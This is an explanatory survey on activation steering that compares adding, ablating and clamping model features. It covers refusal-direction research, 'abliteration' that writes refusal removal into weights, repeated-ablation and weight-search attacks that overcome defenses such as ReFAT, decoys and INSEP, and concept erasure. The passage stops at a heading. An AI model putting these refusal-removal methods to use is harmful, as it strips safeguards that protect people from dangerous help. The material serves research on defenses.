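# Amplifying desired features versus ablating undesired ones for controlling model behavior

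## Adding, removing and clamping a feature

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. It requires no rewording of the prompt and, in most versions, no further training. The two broad approaches are to strengthen a feature associated with a behavior researchers want, such as caution or honesty, and to remove a feature associated with a behavior they do not want. The approaches use different arithmetic, which influences which prompts an edit affects, how easily someone can undo it and how much else it disturbs.

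### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps a running vector for each token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which it updates layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

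x_mid = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP step processes each token on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. The stream is a convenient place to intervene because layers only add to it, so it carries forward anything an experimenter adds just as it carries forward a layer's output.

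Most of the experiments assume that the model represents a feature, a property of the text or of the model's own state, as a direction in this space. If r is a unit vector in that direction, the dot product r·h measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation h.

A model seems to represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, which is known as superposition, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes how a measurement along one direction therefore also picks up the features that overlap with it. Adding, removing or clamping a feature along one direction also affects overlapping features, so none of these edits is perfectly targeted. In an example from *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering a feature with many close neighbors made the model refuse at a much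 lower strength than steering an isolated feature did.

### Two ways to find a direction

The simpler method, difference in means, starts from a concept that the researcher has already named. Arditi and colleagues wanted the direction for refusal, so they ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations in each group and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

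They did this at every layer and at each token position after the instruction, then kept the candidate that worked best on another 32 prompts of each kind. The length of the resulting vector is the distance between the two averages, which gives a natural unit for the size of an edit.

Subtraction helps isolate a feature because activations share a large common offset from zero. In the blog post *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then listed the vocabulary words closest to each average. All three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After ojorgensen subtracted the overall average, the fantasy list began with "Elven" and "warrior", and the science fiction list with "cosmic" and "interstellar".

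Early steering experiments subtracted a single contrasting prompt. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), Turner and colleagues built vectors from pairs such as "Love" and "Hate", and Rimsky and colleagues later averaged over many pairs to make the vectors more robust. Subtraction removes the offset the prompts share, but it can also introduce a second feature. As ojorgensen points out, "love minus hate" means both more love and less hate, unless the two are opposite ends of one line.

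The other method starts with no concept at all. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder half computes a strength z for each feature and sets negative values to zero. The decoder half rebuilds the activation:

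h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

Here b is a constant vector, d₁ to d_F are the learned directions, and F is the size of the dictionary, about 34 million in the largest case. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which forces most strengths to zero. On average, fewer than 300 features were active, or "fired", on a given token. After training, researchers work out what a feature stands for, mainly by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly.

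The dictionary approximates the model's activations. When Templeton and colleagues rebuilt activations from their features, the results accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the features may miss up to 35% of it.

### The three operations

**Addition** puts a fixed multiple of the direction into the activation:

h' = h + a·r

The number a sets how much of the feature is added, and a negative a subtracts it. The change is the same for every activation h. Arditi and colleagues add their full difference-in-means vector at every token, but only at the layer it came from.

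**Directional ablation** removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With r of length one,

h' = h − r(r·h)

The product r·h measures how much of the feature is present, and the formula subtracts that amount, so there is no strength to choose. Arditi and colleagues apply the formula at every layer and every token, since a later layer could otherwise add the direction back to the residual stream. The formula also extends to several directions at once. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) project out the whole subspace they span.

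Ablation sets the component to zero, which may not be a neutral value when activations are far from zero. An "affine" variant, which *Centered Ablation* (2026) credits to Marshall and colleagues, instead sets the component to its average on harmless prompts.

A projection can also go permanently into the weights. Take each matrix W that writes to the residual stream (the embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and MLP steps) and replace it with

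W' = W − r(rᵀW)

Every column of the new matrix is perpendicular to r, so the model can no longer write anything along that direction. Any bias vectors added to the stream must also be made perpendicular to r. Arditi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to ablating the direction while the model runs, and they estimate that it costs under five dollars of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. A fixed addition can also be made permanent, as a bias vector at the chosen layer.

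**Clamping** sets the strength of an SAE feature to a chosen value c. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it as overwriting one entry in the list of strengths and leaving the others as they were. In terms of the activation, for a feature with strength z and direction d, that amounts to

h' = h + (c − z)·d

The value c may be high, zero or negative. The effect also depends heavily on whether the clamp is conditional, which the word "clamping" leaves unclear. A conditional clamp applies the edit only where the feature fires (z above zero) and leaves all other activations unchanged. The best-known demonstrations used an unconditional clamp. *Scaling Monosemanticity* held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum value on prompts unrelated to the bridge, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When c is that large, c − z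 is nearly the same everywhere, so the clamp is effectively an addition.

Clamping a feature to a moderate value c can weaken it in some places and strengthen it in others. If c is 5, the clamp weakens the feature where its strength was 8 and strengthens it where its strength was 2. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses addition rather than clamping to avoid this.

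### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with the feature along r = (1, 0) and everything else the model uses in the second coordinate. One input gives the activation (3, 4), where the feature has strength 3, and another gives (0, 4), where it is absent.

| Operation | (3, 4) becomes | (0, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2r | (5, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Subtract 3r | (0, 4) | (−3, 4) |
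| Ablate r | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Clamp to −2 only when the feature fires | (−2, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Clamp to −2 always | (−2, 4) | (−2, 4) |

Addition moves both inputs by the same amount, even though the second doesn't contain the feature. Ablation and the conditional clamp depend on how much of the feature is present, so they leave the second input unchanged. Subtracting 3r and ablating r give the same result on the first input, and someone who tested only on prompts containing the feature would take them for the same operation. On the second input, subtraction lowers the feature to −3, a value the model may rarely or never produce on its own.

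The contrast is less sharp in a real model. Because of the common offset and the overlap between directions, r·h is rarely exactly zero, so ablation also slightly changes the activations on unrelated inputs. A conditional clamp depends on the encoder detecting the feature correctly. Shi and colleagues describe a case in Google's Gemma-2-2B where an SAE feature for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature activated instead. A clamp on the S feature would have missed that word.

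Results differ on whether adding or clamping controls a model better, and the arithmetic doesn't settle the question. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to make a Llama model bring up the Eiffel Tower, found that clamping got the concept into the text more often than adding did, without reducing fluency. It notes that AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, had reported otherwise for Gemma models. It also found that the useful range of steering strengths was narrow, around half the typical size of an activation at the steered layer.

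### Which feature, and which operation

"Amplifying the desired" and "ablating the undesired" each combine a choice of feature (desired or undesired) with a choice of operation. Any feature can go with any operation, and researchers have tried all the combinations below. The last cell refers to Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, who tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models.

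| | Desired feature | Undesired feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Addition** | Adding the "Love" activations to make GPT-2 XL more loving | Subtracting the "Hate" activations in the same edit |
| **Directional ablation** | Projecting out the refusal direction, which disables a safety behavior | Projecting out whatever reveals an attribute such as gender, as LEACE and other erasure methods do |
| **Clamping** | Turning up a refusal feature | Setting biology features to negative values, as Farrell and colleagues did |

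Subtracting an undesired direction (the top right cell) causes the most confusion because it resembles removal. It is addition with a negative sign, so it shifts the activations on every input and requires choosing a strength. Clamping a feature to a negative value also goes further than removing it. Farrell and colleagues found that setting the biology features to zero was ineffective and that they had to clamp them to negative values.

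Which features are "desired" also depends on who is editing the model. A developer who wants a chat model to refuse harmful requests can use the same vector as someone who wants to jailbreak it by removing those refusals.

Comparing the addition of a good feature with the ablation of a bad one changes both the feature and the operation. If addition works better, either difference could be the reason, and separating them requires holding one fixed. One way to do that is to use a single direction for both operations. Wang and colleagues explain that addition then shows whether the direction is sufficient to produce the behavior, while ablation gives evidence on whether the behavior needs it.

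Even so, researchers rarely treat adding and ablating equally. Arditi and colleagues add at one layer but ablate at every layer. Wang and colleagues search for the best layer and strength when they add, but by default they ablate over the middle third of the layers. Some of the differences that such papers report between the operations may come from where, and how carefully, the researchers applied them.

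### Three tests of an edit

It is easy to get the intended effect on the prompts that produced the direction. A reliable edit has to pass harder tests, which researchers now run in reasonably standard ways.

**Generalization** is whether the effect holds on new prompts, in new contexts and in other models. Researchers usually find the direction on one set of prompts and count successes on another. Wang and colleagues also test the same directions in four settings, with 50 prompts each: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful ones, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything. A direction that controls refusal only in the first setting represents something narrower than refusal.

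Results also depend on how success is measured. Arditi and colleagues score a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and they acknowledge that this does not measure whether the reply makes sense. An ablation that reduced the model to gibberish would therefore count as a success, so they add a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. Wang and colleagues count a reply as a success only if it is coherent and either shows the behavior when a direction is added or lacks it when a direction is ablated.

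**Resistance to reversal** is how well an edit holds up when someone tries to bring back what it suppressed. An attacker, or a researcher playing one, may try cleverer prompts, edit the activations or weights in the opposite direction, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples). Researchers usually report how much was recovered, for instance as the share of harmful requests the model answers after the attack, or its score on exam questions about a subject it had supposedly lost.

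Subtracting a·r exactly reverses addition, but ablation can't be reversed because it destroys the information along the ablated direction. In the worked example, both inputs end up at (0, 4), so that vector can no longer be used to distinguish them. The model may still carry the same information along other directions, and further training may teach it to use them.

In practice, the choice of method often depends on who has access to the weights. Shi and colleagues point out that edits made while the model runs leave the trained weights intact, so anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the edit. This limits any claim that such an edit makes a model unlearn something. Writing the projection into the weights prevents this, but fine-tuning could still undo the edit. Changes made by training can also be easy to undo. Arditi and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues, who fine-tuned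 a model to be less toxic and found that rescaling a small number of weights reversed the change.

**Side effects** are unintended changes to the model. Most papers test the model on standard benchmarks before and after the edit. Arditi and colleagues use MMLU (questions from many academic subjects), ARC (school science), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions designed to elicit common falsehoods), and they also measure how well the edited model predicts ordinary text. *Pre-Intervention Prediction* instead measures how much an edit disturbs a fixed set of other features further downstream in the model.

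General exams can miss damage close to the target, such as when a model loses some harmless biology knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge. Shi and colleagues therefore ask for three measurements over a range of doses: the target behavior, the behaviors that should stay the same, and general ability. Results at a single dose don't show how these trade off. In the AxBench results they review, models followed instructions less well as the dose went up with every method tested.

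The side effects of steering should also be compared with those of the alternatives. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, discussed a case where developers used SAE features to stop a model from putting regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) into the software tests it wrote. The company with the problem had already tried better prompts, but each fix made the model misbehave somewhere else. Marks was surprised that steering had fewer side effects than a written instruction, and wanted independent confirmation that no simple change to the prompt would have worked. A commenter asked why the developers didn't just detect the regular expressions in the output and sample again.

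## Refusal: adding and removing the same direction

Researchers have compared adding and removing a direction most directly on refusal, because the same vector can be used for both. Safety training makes chat models decline to help with crimes, and Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that one direction per model could switch this behavior on or off. They tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and computed each direction as a difference in means.

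### Switching refusal on and off

Arditi and colleagues switched refusal on by adding the direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. The models started refusing these instructions, which they would normally answer. Gemma 7B, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The reply gives a made-up reason and not just a stock phrase, so the edit seems to act on something earlier than the choice of words.

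Ablating the direction switched refusal off. Given 100 harmful instructions, Llama-3 8B used a refusal phrase in 95% of its replies without the edit and 1% with it. The share of replies that Llama Guard 2 judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Some of that 15% were harmless answers rather than refusals. The edited Llama-3 70B gave a similar answer when asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explaining that it is round.

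The direction seems to exist before safety training. Arditi and colleagues ran the "base" versions of four models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse. On harmful prompts, the base models' activations lined up with the refusal direction about as closely as the chat models' did. Safety training may therefore connect refusal to a representation the model already has. This also makes the name "refusal direction" a little uncertain, and they acknowledge that the vector could represent something like "harm" or "danger".

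A system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) can bring back much of the refusal that ablation removed, in some models but not others. On a second set of harmful requests, the ablated Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% when it had no system prompt. With Llama-2's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, it complied with 22.6%. The ablated Qwen 7B complied with 75% to 79% with or without a system prompt, and giving it Llama-2's system prompt made no real difference.

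### What the edit costs

Arditi and colleagues wrote the ablation into the models' weights and ran standard benchmarks before and after the edit. The table gives the score after the edit for the largest model in each family, with the change in points in parentheses.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.8 (+0.1) | 51.7 (+0.2) | 31.3 (−0.7) | 44.7 (−2.4) |
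| Yi 34B | 73.5 (−1.4) | 65.6 (+0.7) | 65.5 (+0.5) | 51.9 (−3.5) |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.1 (+0.1) | 65.2 (−0.2) | 54.5 (+1.5) | 51.8 (−1.0) |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.8 (−0.1) | 71.5 (−0.3) | 90.8 (−0.4) | 59.5 (−2.3) |
| Qwen 72B | 76.5 (−0.7) | 67.2 (−0.4) | 76.3 (+0.8) | 55.0 (−1.4) |

Scores on tests of knowledge, school science and arithmetic barely changed in these models. The clearest exception was a smaller model, Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by as much as 5.9 points in Yi 6B.

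Removing the tendency to refuse also seems to have weakened the tendency to contradict, which probably explains the TruthfulQA drop better than a general loss of knowledge does. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a good answer often has to reject the question. Asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unedited Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the ablated version suggested reasons for a cover-up. MMLU would not have detected this side effect, which is closely related to refusal. A later safety benchmark reuses these methods to test for side effects of this kind.

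Adding the refusal direction and ablating it have opposite aims, so their side effects are hard to compare. For a fairer comparison, Arditi and colleagues also disabled refusal by subtracting the direction. On Llama-3 8B, subtraction and ablation had nearly the same intended effect. Both reduced the share of replies containing refusal phrases to 1%, and Llama Guard 2 classified 16% of replies as safe after subtraction and 15% after ablation. The two edits can therefore be compared by how much damage they do elsewhere.

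Damage here means an increase in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. On general web text, ablation changed the loss by less than 0.03 in every model, while subtraction raised it by between 0.04 and 0.34. The gap was larger on the models' own replies to harmless prompts. Llama-3 8B's loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction, and Gemma 2B's rose from 0.254 to 0.311 with ablation and to 0.853 with subtraction. Results were mixed only on a set of instructions and answers written by other systems, where subtraction did slightly better than ablation in four of the five Llama models.

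Arditi and colleagues conclude that ablating the refusal direction is more targeted than subtracting it. As in the worked example, harmless prompts have little of the refusal component, so subtraction pushes them well below their usual range, while ablation moves them much less.

The comparison is not quite even. The subtraction took place at only one layer, and Arditi and colleagues had chosen each direction partly because ablating it barely changed the output on harmless prompts. They applied no such test to subtraction. This selection favored ablation, though it would be surprising if it explained a gap that appears in all 13 models' own replies.

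### Sufficient and necessary

Arditi and colleagues describe their direction as both sufficient and necessary for refusal because adding it produces refusals and ablating it stops them. These terms describe results on the tested prompts, so they are weaker claims than logical sufficiency and necessity. A direction can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has other ways to refuse, or necessary without being sufficient if refusal also requires something else.

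A test of necessity needs a control, because an edit that does enough damage will stop almost any behavior. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes such a control in its study of a different behavior, replies that "derail". The researchers split their data in half and found a direction from each half. Ablating the direction cut derailed replies from 21 of 50 to 9 in one test and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 replies each time but did not stop the derailing. The effect was therefore specific to the direction, but the direction was only partly necessary, because some replies still derailed without it.

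Results for refusal also vary outside text-only models. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how far ablation shifted the first token of a reply toward compliance in models that take speech as input. A compliant start did not guarantee a harmful answer, and the share of refusals that ablation turned into harmful answers ranged from 75% in one model to zero in another. The experiments also suggest that the direction relates to refusal rather than to harm itself, one of the interpretations Arditi and colleagues had left open.

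### Why zero may be the wrong target

In the worked example, zero meant that the feature was absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that zero has no such meaning in a real model, which is why their variant of ablation aims for a reference average instead. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the reference average supplies the constant. With r of length one, the full edit is

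h' = h − r(r·h) + (m + a·d)·r

Here m is the average of r·h on harmless prompts, and d is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. The first two terms are ordinary ablation. The last term sets the activation's position along r, which is the harmless average when a is 0 and the harmful average when a is 1.

Suppose that harmless prompts in the worked example average 1 along r instead of 0. The affine edit with a = 0 then adds one line to the table:

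| Operation | (3, 4) becomes | (0, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate r | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Move r to the harmless mean of 1 | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |

Both edits set the two inputs to the same value and differ only in which value they use. A difference of 1 between those values may not matter. But if activations on harmless prompts averaged 50 and were rarely more than a few units from that, ablation would move every activation to a value the rest of the network had never processed.

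Something like this seems to have happened when Marshall and colleagues tested Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. The model produced strings of digits and word fragments with plain ablation, but wrote coherent text with the affine edit. When they inspected the activations, they found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. This is a single failure in an unusual architecture, and Arditi and colleagues had no such trouble with their 13 transformers, but it shows that the side effects of ablation depend on where a model's activations lie.

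The affine edit also gives more predictable control than addition. Addition keeps the prompt's own value along the direction, so after the same amount is added, the model can still refuse a harmful prompt and answer a harmless one. The affine edit first removes that value, so the coefficient a alone should determine whether the model refuses. Across ten models, Marshall and colleagues found that the affine edit came closer to this ideal than addition did, though refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts still differed somewhat at the same a. In early tests, they replaced the projection with LEACE, a more thorough erasure method, and control often got worse.

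The reference point also matters when developers add refusal as a safeguard. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses a refusal direction taken from text to make models that accept images refuse unsafe images. The method first centers the activations, using the average activation on plain colored images. Without centering, the models also refused safe inputs, presumably because images add their own offset to the activations, which the method treated as a sign of danger.

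### How many directions refusal has

A model may decline a request because it is dangerous, too vague, or beyond the model's ability. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 such categories of refusal and found that they pointed different ways, with the safety-related ones closer to each other than to the rest. But adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more bad requests and also more good ones. Ablating them had more distinct effects, because other components of refusal remained after each ablation. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that these results arise because the categories share a core of refusal features, and each has a few more that shape its style.

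*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that steering changed the style of Gemma-2-9B's refusals. When asked to reveal its system prompt, the steered model still refused, but in the language of a content-policy refusal. So producing a behavior by adding a direction is weak evidence that it is *the* direction for that behavior, since adding many different vectors can have the same effect.

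In October 2026, Wang and colleagues defined the steering dimensionality of a behavior as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it. Control should improve as they add directions, up to that number, and then level off. They used three methods to build sets of one, two, three and five directions from 200 contrasting pairs, then tested the sets on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, sampling three replies to each test prompt.

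A single direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. Adding it induced refusal almost as well as adding larger sets of directions did, and ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful requests, even when the prompt also told the model to refuse them. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues. The direction is not unique, though, because all three methods produced directions that worked on Qwen, and two of them did on Llama.

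By contrast, ablating the safety direction did little when a model refused only because it had been told to refuse everything. Wang and colleagues therefore built new directions from pairs of refusing and agreeing answers to harmless questions, but even five of these did not give reliable control. On Llama, ablation was ineffective in all four test settings. On Qwen, it changed the refusals, but replies began to lose coherence when three or five directions were removed. The same happened with the safety directions.

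The safety directions came from activations on prompts, before the model had written anything, whereas the new ones came from activations at the end of finished answers. A direction that distinguishes a refusal from an agreement after the fact may not be the one that leads the model to refuse, so the results do not establish that instructed refusal is simply more complicated. Wang and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear, and they tested only two fairly small models. Still, in both models, a direction that fully controls refusal of harmful requests may have little effect on a refusal with another cause, even when the two replies look alike.

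### Defending refusal against ablation

Ablation is a way to reverse a developer's safety training. Users call it "abliteration" when the change is written permanently into a model's weights. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that public sites already host thousands of models with their refusals removed. Several groups have tried to make refusal harder to ablate by spreading it out or hiding its direction.

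**Longer refusals.** Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is easy to isolate because models refuse in short, formulaic sentences. They built a dataset of 4,289 harmful prompts, each with a reply that gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then explains the ethical reason. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers and fine-tuned three small models on the combined dataset.

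After ablation, the original models refused between 14% and 21% of 550 harmful questions, while the models with extended refusals still refused between 91% and 97%. Their internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts also stayed further apart. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablation shrank the distance between the two groups by 38% in the original model and by 13% in the model with extended refusals.

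The defense lowered MMLU scores by about one point before any attack. Ablating the defended models did more harm, lowering Llama-2-7B's score from 46.4 to 41.8 and making about one in ten of its replies incoherent. The attacker is left with a worse model, which could count as a benefit of the defense. But the incoherence also makes the refusal figures harder to interpret, because an incoherent reply, like a refusal, gives no harmful help.

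An earlier defense, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), which introduced ReFAT, reports that some optimized attack prompts still succeeded. Those prompts often created a linguistic context very different from that of the harmless instructions used to compute the direction.

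In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) point out that removing one refusal feature was enough to disable refusal in four models, even though models already have several such features. Their method finds a refusal direction, projects it out and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the new direction the model uses to refuse, projects out both and trains again. Each round should add another independent way to refuse.

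Across six kinds of jailbreak prompt, the resulting models complied with 1.6% of attacks on average and still answered 88.5% of benign requests. All six kinds also weakened the refusal direction inside the model, by up to 83%, so they work partly by the same mechanism as ablation. Because these attacks changed only the prompt, the results do not show how well the models would resist someone who edits the weights.

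**Refusal aliases.** Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tries to make the direction harder to find, without any further training. In the simplest version, the method changes a matrix W that writes to the residual stream into

W' = W − r(rᵀW) + s(rᵀW)

The first two terms are the same projection that removes refusal. The third adds the removed signal back along s, a small random vector called the "alias". Later layers would not process the alias as they did the original signal, so the method also adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream to restore their original outputs. An attacker who compares average activations should then find a much weaker contrast.

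Truong measured refusal with a score that is not a percentage and can fall below zero. On Llama-3-8B, ablation lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without the defense and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. On Gemma-2-9B, the score after ablation was −16.0 without the defense and −1.3 with it, so the defense helped a great deal but the attack still partly worked. The defense lowered Llama's MMLU score by less than half a point, but it lowered Gemma's from 74.1% to 69.3% and Gemma's GSM8K score from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong tested only one attack and acknowledges that a more persistent search might find the alias.

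Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal unchanged and add a stronger decoy signal. They repurpose a few MLP neurons that contribute little, so that when the refusal component of the activation is large, as on harmful prompts, each neuron writes a strong signal perpendicular to the refusal direction. An attacker who computes the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts then gets a direction that points mostly at the decoy. If the decoy part of the difference is ten times as long as the refusal part, the attacker's direction has a cosine of only about 0.1 with refusal, and ablating it leaves refusal nearly intact.

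Their comparison on Llama-3-8B is especially useful because it tests more than a single ablation. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered under each of three attacks: one ablation, the worst of up to eight rounds in which the attacker estimated the direction again, and an automated search over weight edits. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that each model answered without any attack. Circuit Breakers and RepBend are defenses that use training to change how a model represents harmful content.

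| Defense | One ablation | Repeated ablation | Automated search | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | – | 88.7 | 94.8 |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1 | 75 | 24.0 | 95.6 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 60 | 85.3 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 58 | 1.3 | 98.4 |
| Decoys | 1.8 | 65 | 18.0 | 91.6 |

All four defenses let through more than half of the harmful requests under repeated ablation, although they nearly solve the problem if judged by the first column alone. (The decoy figure in the first column is for a version with several groups of decoys, and the other decoy figures are for a single group.) The defenses rank differently again under the automated search, where RepBend holds up and ReFAT offers almost no protection. As a side effect of its resistance, ReFAT also refuses many harmless requests, and its replies got much worse under repeated ablation, so its 60% probably makes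 it look better than it is.

The decoys made the model slightly too cautious. Muhamed and colleagues corrected this with ablation, the same operation that attackers use to remove refusal. They found a direction for over-refusal from harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused, and projected it out of the weights. The share of harmless requests that the model answered rose from 91.6% to 99.2%, with no loss of protection against a single ablation.

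**Removing the contrast.** Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that earlier defenses fail under repeated attack because harmful and harmless prompts remain easy to tell apart inside the model. An attacker with new prompts can always estimate a new direction. Their defense, published in November 2026, trains the model to reduce

(average of r·h on harmful prompts − average of r·h on harmless prompts)² ÷ (sum of the two variances)

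This is large when the two groups form separate clusters along r and close to zero when they overlap. The training recomputes r at every step and concentrates on the prompts that are easiest to separate. Other terms in the training objective keep the model refusing and answering the same prompts as before.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses, including ReFAT and refusal aliases, under five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They scored coherence, directness and over-refusal as well as harm. INSEP had the best average combined score. The comparison did not include extended refusals, so how well they withstand these attacks is still unknown.

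Neither Brugere and colleagues nor Muhamed and colleagues tested attackers who fine-tune the model, which is a serious gap for anyone releasing weights. When Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on harmful examples, its refusal phrases disappeared entirely. Defenses against ablation make the easiest attack harder, since ablation needs no harmful answers to train on, but resistance to ablation is little evidence of resistance to further training.

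INSEP is also similar to concept erasure, although the two have opposite purposes. Concept erasure makes two groups of inputs impossible to separate with any linear test, and Brugere and colleagues note that applying it to refusal would remove the refusals too. Their defense preserves refusal by forcing the model to encode it in a form that projecting out the estimated direction cannot remove.

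## Concept erasure and what its guarantee covers

All the defenses of refusal are supported only by tests, so a new attack can overturn a good result. Concept erasure is the only form of removal that has a mathematical proof. It edits a model's activations so that a classifier can no longer use them to predict a chosen attribute, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Researchers developed it mainly for fairness, to keep classifiers from relying on gender or race, and for interpretability, where they delete a concept to see how the model's output changes.

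The proof is exact, but it covers only linear classifiers, which multiply each number in an activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. The rest of a neural network also uses nonlinear operations, so the proof alone doesn't establish what the network can still do with the edited activations.

### From repeated projection to a formula

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an early method from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and ablates the direction given by the classifier's weights. It then trains a new classifier on the edited activations and repeats the process.

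*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) shows why INLP can delete more than it needs to in the case of linear regression. Let X be the matrix of activations, one per row, and y the list of attribute values, both centered on zero. INLP first removes the direction of the weights that best predict y, which are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. But to make prediction impossible, it has to remove the direction Xᵀy, which is proportional to the covariance between the activations and the attribute. The two directions usually differ, so INLP starts with the wrong one and needs extra rounds.

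R-LACE is a game between two players. One chooses classifier weights to minimize the prediction loss, and the other chooses a projection, which may delete at most k dimensions, to maximize it. The players take turns making small improvements. The game has no known exact solution for classification, so R-LACE searches over weighted averages of projections, which are easier to optimize.

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a formula. In a test on BERT, an older Google language model, deleting one dimension left linear classifiers no better than chance at detecting gender. The method ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE.

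### The theorem

Let h be an activation and z a label that sorts inputs into two or more classes. Belrose and colleagues proved that the following conditions are equivalent, so if one holds, they all do:

1. The activations "linearly guard" the label, meaning that no other set of vectors would make it harder to predict with a linear classifier.
2. For every convex loss, the best linear classifier does no better than the best constant guess.
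3. Every class has the same average activation.
4. Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with every class.
5. Every linear function of h has the same average value in every class.

Condition 3 implies condition 2. A linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class average. When the loss is convex, spreading points around that average cannot lower the average loss, so the classifier does no better than if every point sat at its class average. If the class averages are all equal, then no linear classifier can beat a constant guess.

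For the reverse step, suppose a constant guess is already best under cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Then no small change to the weights can lower the loss, and working out that condition gives equal class averages. Condition 4 follows because

Cov(hᵢ, zⱼ) = pⱼ × (average of hᵢ in class j − overall average of hᵢ)

where hᵢ is coordinate i of the activation, zⱼ is 1 for inputs in class j and 0 otherwise, and pⱼ is the share of inputs in class j.

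Steering by adding or subtracting a fixed vector can't erase a concept in this sense. It shifts every activation by the same amount, so all covariances and the distances between classes stay the same. Shrinking a direction without removing it doesn't erase the concept either, because a new classifier can compensate with larger weights. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows this for a family of soft filters.

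The word "convex" in condition 2 also matters. Suppose activations have one dimension, one class sits at −2 and 2, and the other at −1 and 1, with all four values equally common. Both averages are zero, so the theorem applies, and a linear classifier trained with a convex loss learns nothing. A cutoff at 1.5 still sorts 75% of the inputs correctly, which the theorem doesn't rule out because the error rate is not a convex loss. A classifier that squares the activation first gets all of them right.

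### The smallest edit

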